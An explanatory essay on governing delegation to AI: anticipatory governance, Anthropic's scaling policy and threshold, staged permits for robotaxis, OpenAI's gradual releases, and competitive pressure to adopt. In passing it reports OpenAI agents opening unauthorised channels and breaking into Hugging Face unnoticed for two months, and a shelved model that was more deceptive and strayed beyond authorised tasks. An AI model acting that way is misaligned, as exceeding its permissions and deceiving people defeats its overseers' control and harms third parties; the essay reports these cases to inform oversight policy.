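Keeping assessors in reserve helps only if the office is right that it may one day need people who can judge claims. Anticipatory governance is meant to provide this kind of foresight without predicting the future. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed the approach with colleagues in the 2000s. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

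### Foresight, engagement and integration

In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand and distinguishes it from prediction. Anticipatory governance has three main parts.

Foresight means writing several plausible futures for people to argue about, without picking the most likely one. For the benefits office, one future might have assessors handling only the hardest claims, and another might have no assessors and a supplier that has doubled its price. In engagement, members of the public discuss these futures with the people building the technology. In integration, social scientists work alongside engineers while the design can still change. Guston argues that each part needs the others. The public needs futures to discuss, and its conclusions reach the laboratory only if someone takes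 them there.

The approach grew out of technology assessment. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) dates technology assessment to the 1960s, when experts began telling policymakers about a technology's likely effects. Parson remarks that such assessments rarely guided decisions in advance. Anticipatory governance made assessment part of the research itself. Responsible innovation, which emerged around 2011, borrowed anticipation from it and adds the broader question of whether an innovation's purpose is worth pursuing.

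The OECD turned the idea into advice for governments in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (including foresight), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The last two fill a gap in Guston's version, since a university centre can explore possible futures but has no power to act on them.

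### The record in nanotechnology

The main trial of the approach was in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that required research on nanotechnology's social effects, attention to social concerns within laboratory research, and regular public input. The National Science Foundation then funded two university centres for 2005 to 2010, giving $6.2 million to Guston's and $5 million to the other. The federal government was spending more than $1 billion a year on nanotechnology, so the two centres together received less than 0.25% of that spending.

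Guston's clearest example of influence comes from a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. After a workshop on possible futures for the device, the researchers changed the focus of their work. In another project, the centre trained ten doctoral students for twenty studies inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the scientists in these laboratories became more aware of their choices, and that some changed how they worked.

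These are the programme's own accounts, and they include no comparison with similar laboratories that had no visitor. Scientists change direction for many reasons, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. An evaluation that assigned visitors at random could have established fairly cheaply whether the visitors caused the changes.

Public engagement has a similar record. In 2008 the centre ran a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement in six places across the United States. Guston considers it proof that ordinary people can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology, but he also asks who would run such a forum to influence policy directly. According to *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, public engagement in Britain between 2005 and 2008 influenced which research received funding. This affected individual grants but fell well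 short of changing the course of nanotechnology.

The same lecture takes seriously an objection from followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who think that only a market can reveal whether people want an innovation. It replies that markets give more weight to the wishes of the rich. For delegation in government, a simpler reply is that a claimant who dislikes the benefits office's software cannot take the claim to a competitor.

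### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought much of this discussion concerned futures that nobody had reason to expect. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common pattern of argument that starts with a possible development, then treats it as certain, and concludes that its consequences demand attention now. For example, if scientists could halt ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to letting people die. From this, some advocates conclude that anyone who questions such research today is already complicit in those deaths.

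The error is easy to make because a chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If an argument has four steps, each 70% likely given the one before, the chance that all four hold is about 24% (0.7⁴). Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening.

The 2008 forum is a fair example of what worried him. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) notes that researchers two decades ago asked the public about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind, and that the technology did not develop in that direction. The forum, the most ambitious American exercise in public engagement on nanotechnology, therefore spent much of its effort on uses that have not come about.

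Guston answers that anticipation offers several futures for discussion without claiming that any of them will happen. This addresses the charge of bad prediction better than the charge of wasted attention, because discussing enhanced minds takes just as much time whether or not anyone treats it as a forecast. In 2014 he also replied to critics who thought the public knew too little about nanotechnology to contribute, or that working so closely with scientists meant sharing their hubris. He conceded that the approach may not be a complete solution but argued that it gives a voice to people whom earlier discussions had left out.

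Urueña's reply is more useful for deciding what to discuss. He separates attempts to predict the future from other ways of using ideas about it, including a critical use in which people ask who is promoting a vision and on what assumptions. If a supplier claims that software will replace all of a ministry's assessors, the ministry could ask what evidence the supplier has, who gains if the ministry believes the claim, and who would be left to check the refusals.

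Events since 2007 have only partly supported Nordmann's objection. One of his examples that year was the argument that if machines acquired ever greater agency, lawmakers would have to hold them criminally responsible. That condition has largely been met within twenty years, as AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own. The predicted legal change has not followed, since the EU's AI Act places its duties on companies and other organisations.

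He also exempted one kind of conditional from his criticism. His example was that if global warming continues on its present course, the sea will cover the Netherlands. People can check whether the trend is real and whether they can stop it, so the statement directs attention to the present. Claims about gradual disempowerment can take either form. "If AI makes human work worthless, states will stop serving their citizens" invites the error he describes. Readers can use staff records to check the trend behind a claim like "If offices keep losing 30% of their assessors a year, 400 will become 23 in eight years."

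*Anticipatory AI Ethics* draws a similar boundary, the technological horizon, around the worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. The essay recommends looking within that horizon for features of a system that make harm more likely, without trying to forecast the overall outcome. It counts early work on discrimination by machine learning as a success of this approach, because researchers warned of the harm to minorities and proposed remedies, and the harm has so far been smaller than their warnings might have led people to fear. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings.

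The horizon suits the effects of single systems much better than aggregate effects, because it requires assuming that institutions stay roughly the same. But the fear about widespread delegation is that the institutions themselves will change.

### Experiments in simulated futures

Rahwan and colleagues propose using experiments to study future technologies. Researchers place present-day participants in a simulated future, randomly vary some feature of it, and measure how the participants behave. The simulation can be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a physical set. In an experiment on robot bosses, researchers secretly controlled the decisions of a humanoid robot that gave people orders, and found that people obeyed it.

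The best-known studies concern self-driving cars. Starting in 2016, researchers asked people whom a car should protect when a crash was unavoidable. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy one that put its passengers first. One online experiment collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. Rahwan and colleagues say that this research informed policy recommendations and later legislation before anyone could buy a fully autonomous car.

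The benefits office could use the same method to study software better than any it can now buy. Experts would secretly write the software's recommendations and include a few wrongful refusals. Trained volunteers would approve or reject each recommendation, with half of them allowed 20 minutes per claim and the other half three. The researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60% in the share who catch a particular error. A ministry could run this study within months and learn, before it adopts the system, whether reviewers can still catch the software's errors in three minutes per claim.

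Rahwan and colleagues identify three reasons such a result could still mislead: people today may not behave as future users will, the real technology may differ from the simulated one, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment might also read more carefully than officials who have been signing refusals for years.

To study aggregate effects with this method, experimenters could build two simulated job markets, have, say, 20% of employers delegate in one and 80% in the other, and compare what happens to wages and hiring. This would isolate the effect on employers who have not delegated, which labour statistics rarely can. But a session of a few hours cannot show what happens once a generation has grown up without the profession. Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to study effects that appear soon and are moderate in size, and to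 break AI into narrower applications such as medical triage. This advice is sensible for designing a valid experiment, but it excludes gradual disempowerment almost by definition.

### Forecasts made by AI

If experiments cannot detect slow social effects, better forecasters might be able to predict them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters, and the professionals did better in the earlier ones. If AI systems can now match them, governments could get professional-quality forecasts on thousands of questions very cheaply.

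AI forecasting would help most with questions that will soon have a clear answer, such as how many assessors the country's benefits offices will employ next December. A ministry could ask for such a forecast every week and would learn quickly whether to trust the forecaster. It would need about 60 answered questions to tell a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time from one whose 80% predictions come true only 65% of the time. If each question took eight years to resolve, the ministry would wait eight years for the first score, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

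A ministry deciding whether to delegate also needs to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. People also need to agree on how to measure influence before any forecaster, human or AI, can be right or wrong about a question such as "Will citizens have less influence over the state in 2040?" Good AI forecasts would therefore ease the information problem for the early indicators of slow effects, but not for the effects themselves.

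### Deciding the response in advance

People can fail to act even on good evidence. An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this. Before the evidence comes in, an organisation commits to taking a stated step if a measurement crosses some threshold. In terms of the dates used earlier, the aim is to bring S, the date at which a measure has enough support, forward to K, the date at which the evidence justifies it. People may also find it easier to agree on a rule while nobody knows whom it will hurt.

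Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a prominent example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Frameworks like this became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

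Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, until 24 February 2026, when the company replaced the policy with a version that left it out. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word. Whatever its merits, the change exposed a weakness in the policy's design, which let the company withdraw its own promise before anyone could see whether it would hold.

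### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Using AI for this research is itself a form of delegation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025.

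*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

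The words "or expect" address the information problem. Benchmark trends reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If the pace of progress doubled and the data took six months to show it, AI would by then have advanced by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

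The threshold was also hard to apply to existing data. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. If the error in such an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the true figure has about a 46% chance of being above the threshold, so the company could defend either answer. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that causes other than AI explained the speed-up of 2025. If a company with complete access to its own records finds the cause this hard to establish, a government studying a whole economy will find it much harder.

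On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Relying on expectations allows earlier action, but outsiders can hardly check them. Anthropic had kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models, and did not identify in the filing which models it meant.

The policy then called more for closer monitoring than for restraint. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal of this last kind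 for its chemical and biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before the announcement. The policy makes more demanding recommendations for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

These measures could reveal problems sooner, which Collingridge would have approved of, but none of them requires Anthropic to delegate less research to AI. The 2023 promise might not have required this either, because it called for a pause only if safeguards had fallen behind.

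*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. The choice of response still matters, because a pause in general release does not by itself limit how much research a company delegates to the models it uses internally.

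Developers are already discussing a new trigger. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies can measure this loss precisely, but it does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also sees drawbacks in the measure but wants to work on shared measures.

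### Triggers that do not wait for proof of harm

Anticipatory governance weakens the dilemma's first premise, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, mainly for effects that people can test in advance. A ministry can test whether officials catch errors when they have three minutes to review each claim, and whether claimants appeal. For aggregate effects, scenarios, experiments and AI forecasts don't provide proof of harm much sooner.

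A trigger can get around this by measuring the ability to reverse course. Suppose parliament decides that benefits offices must keep at least 100 of their original 400 assessors, a level from which they could rebuild in two years. Officials would only have to count assessors, without showing that delegation has harmed anyone. If the number falls by 30% a year, the rule takes effect after about four years, roughly four years before a slow decline in junior hiring would become statistically clear. If it falls by 10% a year, the hiring decline becomes clear first, with 172 assessors still in post. The rule therefore takes effect before the evidence is clear only where waiting for it would be dangerous.

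This challenges the third premise, that knowledge comes after the last chance to act, by tying the intervention to C, the last practical date, instead of K. Keeping 100 assessors at work costs about $9 million a year more than using software alone, and people could reasonably argue for a different number. The floor would also face the pressure that ended Anthropic's promise. A ministry short of money could lower it to 50 as easily as Anthropic rewrote its policy, unless a statute sets the number and changing it takes a public vote.

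## Staged adoption, and whether competition allows it

A legal minimum number of assessors limits how far delegation can go, but not how quickly it gets there. Staged adoption controls the pace by having an organisation extend its use of a technology in steps, taking each step only after someone has examined the results of the last. Small early steps let the organisation learn while its decisions are still easy to reverse.

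They also take time. Suppose that for three months software decides a random 5% of claims at the benefits office, which handles two million a year, and officials re-examine every claim it refuses. If the software wrongly refuses one claim in 200, the officials will find about 125 such cases, more than enough to reveal the fault. But officials cost $18 more per claim than software, so the office gives up nearly $9 million in savings during the trial. In the earlier example, an office that had dismissed its assessors lost $51 million to such a fault. The trial is worthwhile if the fault is more than about 17% likely. A year-long trial would be worthwhile only if the fault were more than about 68% likely, so a stage should last only as long as the office is still learning from it.

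Staged adoption works only under four conditions:

- Each stage is informative about the next.
- The effects of a stage appear before the next step.
- Stepping back is possible.
- Someone has the authority to hold adoption at the current stage.

### Permits for driverless cars

California's rules for driverless cars are a good test of these conditions. A manufacturer needs permission for each of three stages: testing with a safety driver at the wheel, testing with no driver, and full deployment. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

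Fifty thousand miles provide little evidence about serious crashes. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one, and a driver twice as dangerous still has a 69% chance. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research with a similar conclusion and notes that no other state requires a specific number of test miles.

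The testing stages can therefore catch a car that often makes mistakes, but most of the evidence about injuries comes after deployment. California also controls deployment in steps. For example, in November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded Waymo's territory, which had mostly been limited to Los Angeles, San Jose and the San Francisco Peninsula (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

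By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. These are the company's own figures, but anyone can check the crash reports they are based on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

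Even the IIHS had to rely on mileage published by Waymo, because companies are not required to publish theirs and Waymo's competitors don't. It could count 50 such crashes involving Cruise, a rival company, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. It concluded that the current data system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. A regulator could therefore reach the last stage without being able to compare the crash rates of the companies it had approved.

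### Holding back Cruise and Waymo

California has twice moved a company back a stage. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, received its deployment permit in September 2021, on the same day as Waymo (California DMV, 2021). California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, travelling about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath.

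The next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but still allowed the company to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). This returned Cruise to the first stage 22 days after the accident. The DMV took half of that time to obtain the full footage, so a regulator's authority to hold a company at a stage is much less useful if the company controls what the regulator sees.

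It can also be unclear who has that authority. The California Public Utilities Commission shares control over robotaxis with the DMV. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city asked the commission to expand the service incrementally, but the commission allowed unlimited expansion.

The second case concerned freeways, where Waymo had started carrying the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, records six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into construction lanes near San Francisco. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated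 the software in 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company must provide evidence that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company also paused freeway rides in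 other states.

The bar is consistent with Waymo's injury figures, which compare its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. City driving had been a poor guide to freeway construction zones, so this step did not meet the condition that each stage be informative about the next. The other conditions held fairly well. The fault appeared within months and before anyone was hurt, passengers could still find a human driver, and the DMV had the power to act.

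Delaying the next stage can also cause harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If they have a similar advantage on freeways, barring them from those roads will lead to some injuries that they would have avoided. The advantage is probably smaller there, since human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, but the public data are not enough to settle the question.

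California may not keep these conditions. In May 2026, according to Sidley, Congress was considering a bill that would stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. If robotaxis one day carry most passengers, few people may still drive for a living, and an order like the one in November would leave many passengers stranded.

### AI that arrives in a software update

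General-purpose AI usually enters an office without a permit. The benefits office's word processor might gain an assistant that summarises files and drafts letters. Officials would start using it because it saved them time, and some would soon be signing its drafts after a quick glance. Because nobody had decided to begin a trial, nobody would have recorded how often officials made mistakes before the assistant arrived. The director might not learn how much officials had delegated until a claimant complained.

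Cars are easier to regulate in stages than general-purpose models because they do one task on public roads, where the state already licenses drivers and crashes are easy to notice. A general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, and requiring a permit for each would be unworkable. A government could instead require permission for particular uses, such as letting a model refuse benefit claims without an official's prior approval. The EU's AI Act also regulates by use, but most office work falls outside its high-risk category.

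### Staging by authority, sector or capability

An organisation can increase a system's authority step by step, from giving advice to acting without review. California's testing stages work this way. The number of times a safety driver has to take over shows roughly how often the car would have failed alone. Similarly, if officials in the benefits office correct one in 100 of the software's draft decisions, the office can expect 20,000 wrong letters a year if it stops requiring approval. That estimate is sound only if officials read the drafts. If they sign 150 a day and miss four out of five of the same errors, they will correct only one draft in 500, and the office will expect 4,000 wrong letters but send 20,000.

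Staging by sector starts with the uses that could do least harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend on the basis of their model of adoption. But results from safe uses may be a poor guide to dangerous ones, even within a single office. Suppose an office handles 2 million claims a year, half of them simple and half complicated, and the software makes mistakes on 0.1% of the simple claims and 2% of the complicated ones. If the office starts with the simple claims and assumes the rest are similar, it will expect 2,000 mistakes a year across all claims but get 21,000. Starting with a small random sample of all claims would be more informative but would put some vulnerable people at risk. The office can avoid this trade-off by running the software on complicated claims while officials continue to decide them.

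Staging by capability means releasing or permitting more powerful models only after people have studied weaker ones. A regulator has few places to check, because only a few companies build the most powerful models. But this kind of staging does not limit what organisations do with the models they already have. A country could halt all new releases and still delegate every benefit claim to existing software. It therefore suits dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with making weapons, while staging by authority is better for most harms of delegation.

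### OpenAI's gradual releases

OpenAI has long argued for staging adoption by capability. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, holding back the largest at first for fear of misuse. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that the company learns from deploying successive systems.

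But even when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, OpenAI can offer it to hundreds of millions of people within days, so nearly all of them could encounter a fault at once. Releasing each model to a small group first would be closer to the method California uses.

OpenAI may also fail to notice effects before it takes the next step. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first opened unauthorised channels in May. OpenAI says it did not detect the activity until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. A company that can miss something for two months in its own test environment will probably take longer to notice gradual changes in its customers' offices.

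OpenAI has nevertheless shown that it can hold back a model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

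OpenAI gave up an important release while competitors were launching their own models, so competition does not always force a company to launch. But OpenAI based the decision on tests before release, so it is not evidence that gradual release reveals problems in time. OpenAI also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Another company under more financial pressure could have decided differently, and seven months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

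### Effects that appear only at the last stage

A deeper problem is that a society can pass every early stage safely and still run into trouble at the last. Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices with 400 assessors each, and every office that delegates to AI dismisses all its assessors. Then a fault appears in the software that the delegating offices share. Each of them needs 100 assessors to check its refusals, and each of the other offices can lend 40. There are enough assessors to lend if up to 28 offices have delegated, but none if all 100 have.

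| Offices that have delegated | Assessors needed | Assessors available to lend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 |

The offices would easily handle any faults at the first two stages, and an evaluator might reasonably report that the system copes well. The shortage begins at 29 offices. An evaluator could predict it by counting the spare assessors, but not from the results of the early stages. One reply is therefore to examine what each stage uses up, as well as how well it went.

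Another reply is to let whole regions adopt at different times, which makes some aggregate effects visible before the entire country has delegated. In the earlier example of junior hiring, a firm that delegated lost 2% of its junior posts as a direct result, and every firm lost up to a further 8% as others delegated. If half the firms in every region delegate, comparing them with their neighbours shows only the 2%. If instead every firm in half the regions delegates and none in the others does, comparing regions shows the full 10%, provided the regions have separate job markets.

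Economists Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this method to study intensive help for young jobseekers in France. Across 235 local areas, they varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help, from none to all. They found that some of the jobseekers who got jobs with this help did so at the expense of others who had received none. Researchers comparing jobseekers within a single area would have counted those gains as a success and missed part of the loss.

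Comparing regions can also reveal an effect sooner. In the earlier example, a slow decline in junior hiring took about eight years to show up in national figures. If ten regions adopted and ten waited, and the two groups started out level, the gap between them would exceed twice its standard error after three years. This assumes that each region's figures vary as much as the national ones did, and independently of the other regions. But the waiting regions would have to hold off for those three years while their firms watched rivals elsewhere cut costs.

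Staggering adoption by region will still not reveal some effects. A national government depends on taxes from the whole country, so delegation to AI in one region hardly changes how much the government needs its citizens. Culture and software markets also cross regional borders. Staggered adoption can therefore provide early evidence about jobs and wages, but much less about the political side of gradual disempowerment.

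### Why competitors do not wait

Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to control in its own right. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought competition between firms or countries could reduce the number of options and make influential people less able to think critically. This happens when everyone takes one future for granted and competes only to get there first. For example, insurers might compete over whose software settles claims fastest, and none would ask whether to pair software with experienced staff instead.

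Torreggiani and colleagues give two historical examples. Industrialists in the age of steam argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. Social media companies raced for users even though, according to internal documents now emerging in court, they knew their products were harming young people. Both races ended badly, so we cannot use them to judge how often competition causes harm. In these cases, though, the people who gained from moving fast were often not the people harmed.

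Firms might rush to adopt AI even if each would prefer to wait. Suppose two insurers each make a profit of $10 million a year. Either could let AI decide claims now, or wait a year for better evidence. An insurer that adopts alone attracts customers with faster decisions and takes $4 million of profit from its rival. Adopting early also costs an insurer $3 million, on average, in mistakes that a year of testing would have prevented. If both adopt now, neither gains customers, but both pay for the mistakes. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars.

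| | B waits | B adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 6, B: 11 |
| **A adopts now** | A: 11, B: 6 | A: 7, B: 7 |

A and B each earn $1 million more by adopting, whatever the other does. So both adopt and earn $7 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had waited. Neither has misjudged the risk, so better information about it would not help them.

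The result holds only if the customers at stake are worth more than the losses from mistakes. Benefits offices cannot take one another's claimants, and in the earlier example each preferred to let the others go first. Two insurers that expect to compete for many years might also delay, since an insurer that adopted first would gain $1 million once and then lose $3 million a year after its rival followed. With hundreds of firms, it is much harder to see who adopted first. An explicit agreement to delay a product could also break competition law, which is a good reason for a government to set the rule.

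### Ways to hold a stage

Both insurers would wait if adopting early cost each of them just over $1 million more. A sector rule with a fine is the most direct way to add that cost. The rule binds every competitor, so an insurer that obeys it does not lose customers to one that ignores it. Massachusetts adopted rules for steam boilers in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and other states followed.

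A jurisdiction's rules apply only within its borders. According to Sidley, developers of driverless trucks made progress in Texas while California effectively barred the trucks. California opened its roads to them in 2026. The state may have decided that the technology was ready, but it also wanted to remain friendly to the industry. It kept adoption staged by requiring ten times as many test miles for trucks as for cars.

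Liability can have the same effect as a fine. Suppose each insurer's mistakes also cost customers $2 million that they currently cannot recover. If an insurer had to compensate them, adopting early would cost it $5 million, more than the $4 million it could take from its rival, and both insurers would wait. Liability works only if customers can prove what went wrong, so it does little about aggregate effects.

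Governments buy a great deal of software, so they can also use procurement. A ministry that buys for 100 benefits offices could decline to buy any system that sends refusals without human approval until the supplier has published its results from the previous stage. Suppliers would then compete to produce good evidence. But a large buyer can also discourage caution, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Genus and Stirling draw a more modest lesson from Collingridge, that governments should avoid favouring one technology with subsidies or tax breaks. This would at least stop governments from adding to the competitive pressure.

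Competition between countries is harder to restrain because no higher authority can fine them. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

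These statements are too vague to hold anyone at a particular stage. "Human control" could mean that an officer studies every target, that an officer approves a list in seconds, or only that someone can switch the system off. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed on something much more specific, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel may be more useful than the general promises, because each country could learn from the other's failures before taking its next step. None of this limits civilian delegation, and the talks on autonomous weapons show how long it can take many countries to agree on even a narrow military use.

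### How competition exposes bad delegations

Competition can also slow bad delegation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. A company with no competitors would have had less reason to notice or care. Competition also gives customers of a faulty supplier another one to switch to.

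Suppose the two insurers' customers could see how often each insurer's software wrongly refused claims, and only half as many as before switched to the one that adopted early. That insurer would gain $2 million from its rival and lose $3 million through mistakes, leaving it with $9 million instead of the $10 million it could earn by waiting. An insurer whose rival had already adopted would also do better to wait, earning $8 million instead of $7 million. Competition would no longer reward early adoption, so both insurers would wait even without a fine.

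For that to happen, the figures must be public and comparable. Robotaxi passengers cannot choose the safest company if only one company publishes its mileage. A government reluctant to restrict adoption could start by requiring every firm to report how many decisions and errors its AI makes, so that customers can compare error rates.

Publishing error rates would not protect people who cannot switch, such as benefit claimants, or give firms a reason to prevent effects that none of them causes alone. If an insurer dismisses its assessors and still offers excellent service, even fully informed customers may choose it, while the country loses people who could do the work without AI. Only a rule that binds all insurers could therefore keep enough assessors in work.
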